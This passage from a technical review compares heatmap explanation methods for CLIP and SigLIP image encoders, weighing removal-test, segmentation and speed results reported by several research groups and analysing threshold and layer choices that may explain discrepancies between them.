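| ViT-bigG/14, negative | 40.06 | 56.56 | 57.95 | 63.32 | 62.62 |
| SigLIP-B/16, positive | 35.10 | 25.85 | 22.35 | – | 18.48 |
| SigLIP-B/16, negative | 41.25 | 44.42 | 47.12 | – | 50.08 |

LeGrad and the decomposition both beat Grad-CAM in every comparison that includes them. The decomposition performs about as well as LeGrad, slightly worse on positive removal and slightly better on negative removal. Its result is more credible because Bousselham and colleagues were presenting LeGrad and had no reason to favor the decomposition. They report no figures for the decomposition on SigLIP.

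Grad-CAM is a weak baseline in this table, since raw attention also beats it in every row. Attention relevance improves on raw attention by 1 to 3.5 points, and the decomposition improves on it by 4 to 9.

On ViT-bigG/14, Grad-CAM's ranking is backwards. Accuracy stays higher when the pixels it ranks most relevant are removed first (57.53) than when the least relevant are removed first, as in negative removal (40.06). Reversing the ranking would roughly swap the two figures, and Grad-CAM would then almost match attention relevance on negative removal. The map evidently does identify which regions matter, but with the wrong sign. This may be because Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by patch tokens, and in CLIP the background tokens often resemble the text more than the object's tokens do.

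The figures for ViT-B/16 show the same reversal, but there is reason to doubt them. With maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, Grad-CAM's area falls from 36.52 to 22.86 on positive removal and rises from 32.01 to 45.26 on negative removal. No other figure for the four CLIP models changes by more than about two points. The two maps are identical for every image the model classifies correctly, which is about 70% of them. If the other 30% produced the whole difference, their average accuracy during positive removal would have to differ by about 45 points between the two maps. That is hard to believe for images the model gets wrong to begin with. A difference in settings, such as the layer, seems more likely.

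The figures for the correct class are therefore safer to rely on for ViT-B/16. On positive removal, Grad-CAM scores 22.86, attention relevance 17.70 and the decomposition 14.26. The latter two still do better than Grad-CAM, but by about 5 and 9 points instead of 18 and 21.

### The choice of layer for Grad-CAM

A poor choice of layer could also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Bousselham and colleagues had chosen layer 8 for ViT-B/16, and they tested two variations on that model, using maps for the correct class.

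| Version on ViT-B/16 | Negative removal | Positive removal |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, class token included in the gradient average | 45.26 | 22.86 |
| Grad-CAM, class token left out | 41.29 | 24.20 |
| Grad-CAM, maps averaged over layers | 45.31 | 22.54 |
| Attention relevance | 49.28 | 17.70 |

Averaging over layers hardly helps. Bousselham and colleagues suggest this is because activations have different ranges in different layers. None of the versions performs nearly as well as attention relevance. The version of Grad-CAM that treats attention heads as channels does worse on this model (39.68 and 34.12), but it beats the patch-token version on the two largest models.

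The choice of layer may still explain the larger gaps on bigger models. Bousselham and colleagues name a layer only for ViT-B/16, and the reversed ranking on ViT-bigG/14 suggests that the layer they used for that model did not suit the method.

### Whether gradients are at fault

Zhao and colleagues compared a different set of methods on ViT-B/16, applying Grad-CAM at the penultimate layer. The first three columns come from removal tests on ImageNet, which used maps for the correct class and measured top-1 accuracy. The last three come from localization tests on ImageNet-S. Lower scores are better only for deletion. CLIP Surgery alters CLIP's attention before drawing its map.

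| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.122 | 0.288 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.138 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 0.185 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| Attention relevance | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.471 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
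| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.576 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP, no spatial weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.836 | 0.516 | 0.331 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.890 | 0.566 | 0.287 |

Attention relevance again beats Grad-CAM overall, so two research groups with different protocols rank the two methods in the same order. Their results differ on raw attention, which does worse than Grad-CAM here but better in Bousselham and colleagues' tests. This comparison doesn't include the decomposition, so the evidence that it beats Grad-CAM in removal tests comes from only one paper.

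Almost all of the advantage of attention relevance comes from insertion. On deletion the two methods are nearly level, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead when measured by top-five accuracy (0.563 against 0.573). The pattern is the same for retrieving the MSCOCO image that matches a caption, where attention relevance scores 0.171 on deletion and 0.154 on insertion, and Grad-CAM scores 0.172 and 0.103. Removing the pixels that either method ranks highest hurts CLIP about equally, but CLIP recognizes more from the pixels that attention relevance selects.

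Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad also rely on gradients, LeGrad almost exclusively, and both far outperform Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's weakness therefore seems to lie in how it uses gradients, which it averages over positions and multiplies by patch tokens.

*From What to How* (2025) found something similar for CLIP's internal components, which it switched off, or back on, in order of their attribution scores. Methods that multiply activations by gradients did best overall. A score based on a component's activation and its direct alignment with the output did about as well when components were switched off, but often did worse when they were switched back on. This favours gradients over direct effects such as those the decomposition measures, although the experiment ranked components rather than image regions.

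Cui and Fan (2026) object in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that Grad-ECLIP explains the wrong model because it runs the last attention layer with a single head. Using a single head reduced CLIP's accuracy from 55.90% to 2.22% on 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with ImageNet's classes. In one example, the altered model scored a mismatched image and caption higher (22.53) than two matching pairs (17.55 and 17.50), yet the heatmaps for the matching pairs looked convincing.

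The objection is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right, but it does not invalidate the removal results. Zhao and colleagues must have measured accuracy on the intact model, since a classifier that is right 2% of the time could not produce an insertion area of 0.384. If a map correctly predicts which pixels the intact model depends on, how it was produced matters less. In any case, LeGrad and attention relevance take their gradients from the unaltered network.

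Cui and Fan, who develop attention-based methods themselves, also reran the removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. Grad-ECLIP did better at every step without spatial weights than with them, reversing the order Zhao and colleagues reported. In the rerun's insertion test, each step restores 10% of the image, so the tenth should restore all of it, but accuracy ends at about 62%, compared with 71% on intact images. Small differences between versions of a method therefore seem less reliable than the large gap to Grad-CAM.

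Zhao and colleagues could apply Grad-CAM only to the image encoder, so it is not included in the comparison for words. When they deleted and inserted caption words, the insertion score minus the deletion score for image retrieval was −0.017 for rollout, 0.006 for attention relevance and 0.030 for Grad-ECLIP.

### Two segmentation results for the decomposition

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their maps on ImageNet-Segmentation and reported the highest mIoU of the methods they compared. When Bousselham and colleagues tested the decomposition on the same dataset, its mIoU was 14 points lower, which put it below Grad-CAM. Both papers report identical figures for Grad-CAM and attention relevance.

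| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Attention relevance | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Decomposition, original result | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Decomposition, rerun | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.40 |
| LeGrad | 77.52 | 58.66 | 82.49 |

mIoU fell from 54.50 to 40.26, but mAP, in the last column, fell by only 0.2 points. Because mAP doesn't depend on a threshold, the two sets of maps seem to have ranked the pixels about equally well. Most of the difference in mIoU probably arose when the maps were thresholded to separate object from background.

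Bousselham and colleagues threshold each map at 0.5. Gandelsman and colleagues do not state their threshold, but say they follow the protocol of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which thresholds each map at its mean. This choice can change the IoU a lot if a map has an isolated peak. Suppose an object covers 60 of 196 patches and the map, scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.4 on the object and 0.1 on the background, except for one background patch at 1. The mean is about 0.2, so thresholding there selects the object and the stray patch, for an IoU of 98%. Thresholding at 0.5 selects only the stray patch, for an IoU of zero. Average precision does not depend on the threshold and is 98% in this example.

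Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map of all class prompts, which could have a similar effect. Bousselham and colleagues do not mention this step. If an isolated peak from a high-norm token appears for every prompt, the subtraction removes it. The values of the other patches then spread over more of the range between 0 and 1, and more of the object passes a threshold of 0.5, although the ranking of most patches hardly changes.

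The prompts also have similar text embeddings. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.59 between the embeddings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Since the decomposition is linear in the text embedding, the map for a typical wrong class contains 0.59 times the map for the right class, plus a part specific to the wrong class. If every pair of classes had this similarity, subtracting the average embedding would make the embeddings almost perpendicular to each other.

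A difference in models is a weaker explanation. The rerun used ViT-B/16, and Gandelsman and colleagues don't say which model they used for their table, but a different model would probably have changed the ranking of pixels and therefore mAP. The rows for the older methods are identical in the two papers, so Bousselham and colleagues may have copied them from the earlier one. If they did and the thresholds differed, then 40.26 and 44.50 are not comparable, and the rerun doesn't show that Grad-CAM segments better than the decomposition.

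mAP is the fairest basis for comparison until someone repeats the test with the same threshold and model for every method. On mAP, the decomposition scores about 11 points higher than Grad-CAM, and attention relevance scores 8 points higher than Grad-CAM. On pixel accuracy, Grad-CAM scores one point higher than attention relevance.

### A wider range of objects

OpenImagesV7 is a harder test because its validation set has 36,702 images and 5,827 class labels. Its annotators marked individual points as on or off an object, so IoU is computed over those points. Bousselham and colleagues again thresholded the maps at 0.5 and chose the best layer for Grad-CAM.

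| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | SigLIP-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 8.75 | 6.85 | 5.82 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.72 | 2.80 | 2.46 | 6.97 |
| Attention relevance | 5.87 | 2.51 | 9.49 | 1.94 |
| Decomposition | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 | – |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 | 25.40 |

Attention relevance scores below Grad-CAM on two of the three CLIP models and on SigLIP. The decomposition scores above Grad-CAM on all three CLIP models, though only barely on ViT-B/16. Most of these scores are so low that the threshold may again be responsible. Attention relevance tends to produce maps with a few sharp peaks, which leave most of the object below 0.5 even when they rank the remaining pixels well. LeGrad's fivefold lead over Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 may be partly due to smoother maps.

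### What the tests reward

On SigLIP, attention relevance clearly beats Grad-CAM on both removal tests, but its segmentation score is less than a third of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM also has the higher mask IoU on ImageNet-S (0.125 against 0.089), even though the highest point of the attention relevance map lies on the object more than twice as often as Grad-CAM's. Mask IoU favors maps that cover the whole object, but a model may recognize a bird from its head alone, and a faithful map would then leave out the rest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their localization tests do not measure faithfulness.

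The model may also rely on what surrounds the object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, and by more than 50 for some classes. The generator may also have changed the objects, so the background may not account for the whole drop. To the extent that the model does rely on the background, a map that highlights it is correct but scores lower on a segmentation test.

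Removal tests have the opposite weakness, because they measure the model's behaviour on unnatural images. Agarwal and colleagues criticize heatmap methods that mask regions with black patches, noise or blur, because the result depends on the filler. The same criticism applies to removal tests, including their own, which use random noise for deletion and a blank canvas for insertion.

One remedy is to look only at the first few steps. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which studies language models that accept images, reports results after 10%, 20% and 30% of the image has changed, on the grounds that large masks, unnatural images and saturation dominate the later steps. The published areas under the curve for CLIP are instead computed up to 50% or 90% of the pixels.

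Rendered images avoid the problem because an experimenter can remove part of an object without leaving a hole. FunnyBirds is a dataset of artificial birds built for this purpose. Bousselham and colleagues used it to test explanation methods on a ViT-B/16 classifier that is not a CLIP model. On the check that deletes parts, Grad-CAM scored 0.68, "Chefer LRP" (apparently the hybrid of 2020) 0.89, and LeGrad 0.92. On sensitivity to the class being explained, the scores were 0.48, 0.95 and 0.97, in the same order. The scores were much closer when one part was deleted at a time, at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.77. Grad-CAM's weakness in removal tests is therefore probably not just an effect of masked images, although these checks did not include the decomposition.

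Statistical significance adds little to the removal results. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of Grad-ECLIP's leads, but they calculate them by pairing two accuracy curves step by step. The images at neighbouring steps have nearly the same pixels, so the steps are far from independent and the p-values overstate the certainty. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Bousselham and colleagues include a random ranking, which would show how much of each area under the curve a method would get by chance.

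### Newer benchmarks

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include comparisons with Grad-CAM, but some add no new measurements. Agarwal and colleagues' removal figures for older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues but have one more decimal place. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, likewise repeat the ImageNet-S figures for the older methods. For object detection on MSCOCO, they report a box accuracy of 12.82% for attention relevance and 11.59% for Grad-CAM. The first figure comes from a vision transformer and the second from a convolutional encoder, so the difference is weak evidence about the methods.

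Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, ran the methods themselves, using OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 5,047 image-class pairs in which the object covers less than 5% of the image. The table gives average precision, which needs no threshold, in percent. CCI, Agarwal and colleagues' method, blocks attention to groups of similar patches and measures how much the score drops.

| Method | VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Pets |
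|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCI | 11.57 | 5.61 | 3.71 | 47.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.84 | 18.90 | 19.13 | 13.50 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 35.88 | 22.46 | 20.88 | 73.05 |
| CLIP Surgery | 37.06 | 26.01 | 22.41 | 63.20 |
| LeGrad | 43.00 | 27.77 | 24.46 | 81.83 |

Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad beat Grad-CAM on all four datasets, so this part of the earlier evidence holds up when tested by researchers with no stake in either method. The gaps on the first three datasets are moderate. For example, LeGrad scores less than twice as high as Grad-CAM on VOC, which suggests that the threshold did inflate LeGrad's lead on OpenImagesV7. The Pets column is based on only 76 cases.

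In its own paper, CCI has the best removal results of any method, with 0.181 for deletion and 0.418 for insertion, yet it falls below Grad-CAM on three of these datasets. Its removal results may be strong partly because it builds its maps by blocking regions, which resembles what removal tests measure. Ye and colleagues may also have tested a weaker version of CCI, since they blocked attention only in the last layer, whereas the original method blocks it in every layer.

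Ye and colleagues tested neither attention relevance nor the decomposition. Bilgiç and colleagues include attention relevance, Grad-CAM and LeGrad in a study of maps that highlight an object even when the prompt names something else. Before computing a map, they remove the directions that the prompt's embedding shares with competing prompts, and they report consistent improvements across five heatmap methods. This correction changes the prompt's embedding rather than the heatmap method, so the improvements do not show which method is more faithful.

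A map that highlights a dog for the prompt "cat" can be correct. The prompts "dog" and "cat" have similar embeddings, so a dog raises the CLIP score for "cat", and a faithful map of that score should show it. The study therefore mainly tests how well a map separates one prompt from another, which matters more for explaining a classification than for explaining a single score.

### Speed

Bousselham and colleagues timed the methods on ViT-B/16 over 1,000 images. Grad-CAM produced 108 maps per second, LeGrad 96, attention relevance 21 and the decomposition 3.8. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the slowness of attention relevance to the matrix products it computes across layers. Zhao and colleagues measured a smaller gap on an RTX 3090 graphics card, where attention relevance took about twice as long as Grad-CAM rather than five times as long. Grad-CAM took 11 milliseconds per image, Grad-ECLIP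 17 and attention relevance 23. *RISE*, which masks the image thousands of times, took more than six seconds.

The decomposition is the slowest of the four in the first comparison, which is surprising because it needs only one forward pass and no gradients. It may be slow because it stores every contribution separately, about 14.5 million numbers per image for ViT-B/16. A single heatmap does not require this, since one can carry the text direction back through the projection and the output matrices and then compute one number per head and token.

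The ranking also changes with the number of prompts. Once the decomposition has summed its contributions into one vector per patch, each further text requires only 196 dot products, while the gradient methods need another backward pass. At the measured speeds, Grad-CAM would take about nine seconds to process 1,000 class prompts for one image if it started over for each prompt. The decomposition would take little more than the quarter of a second it needs for the first map. The two methods would take the same time at about 28 prompts.
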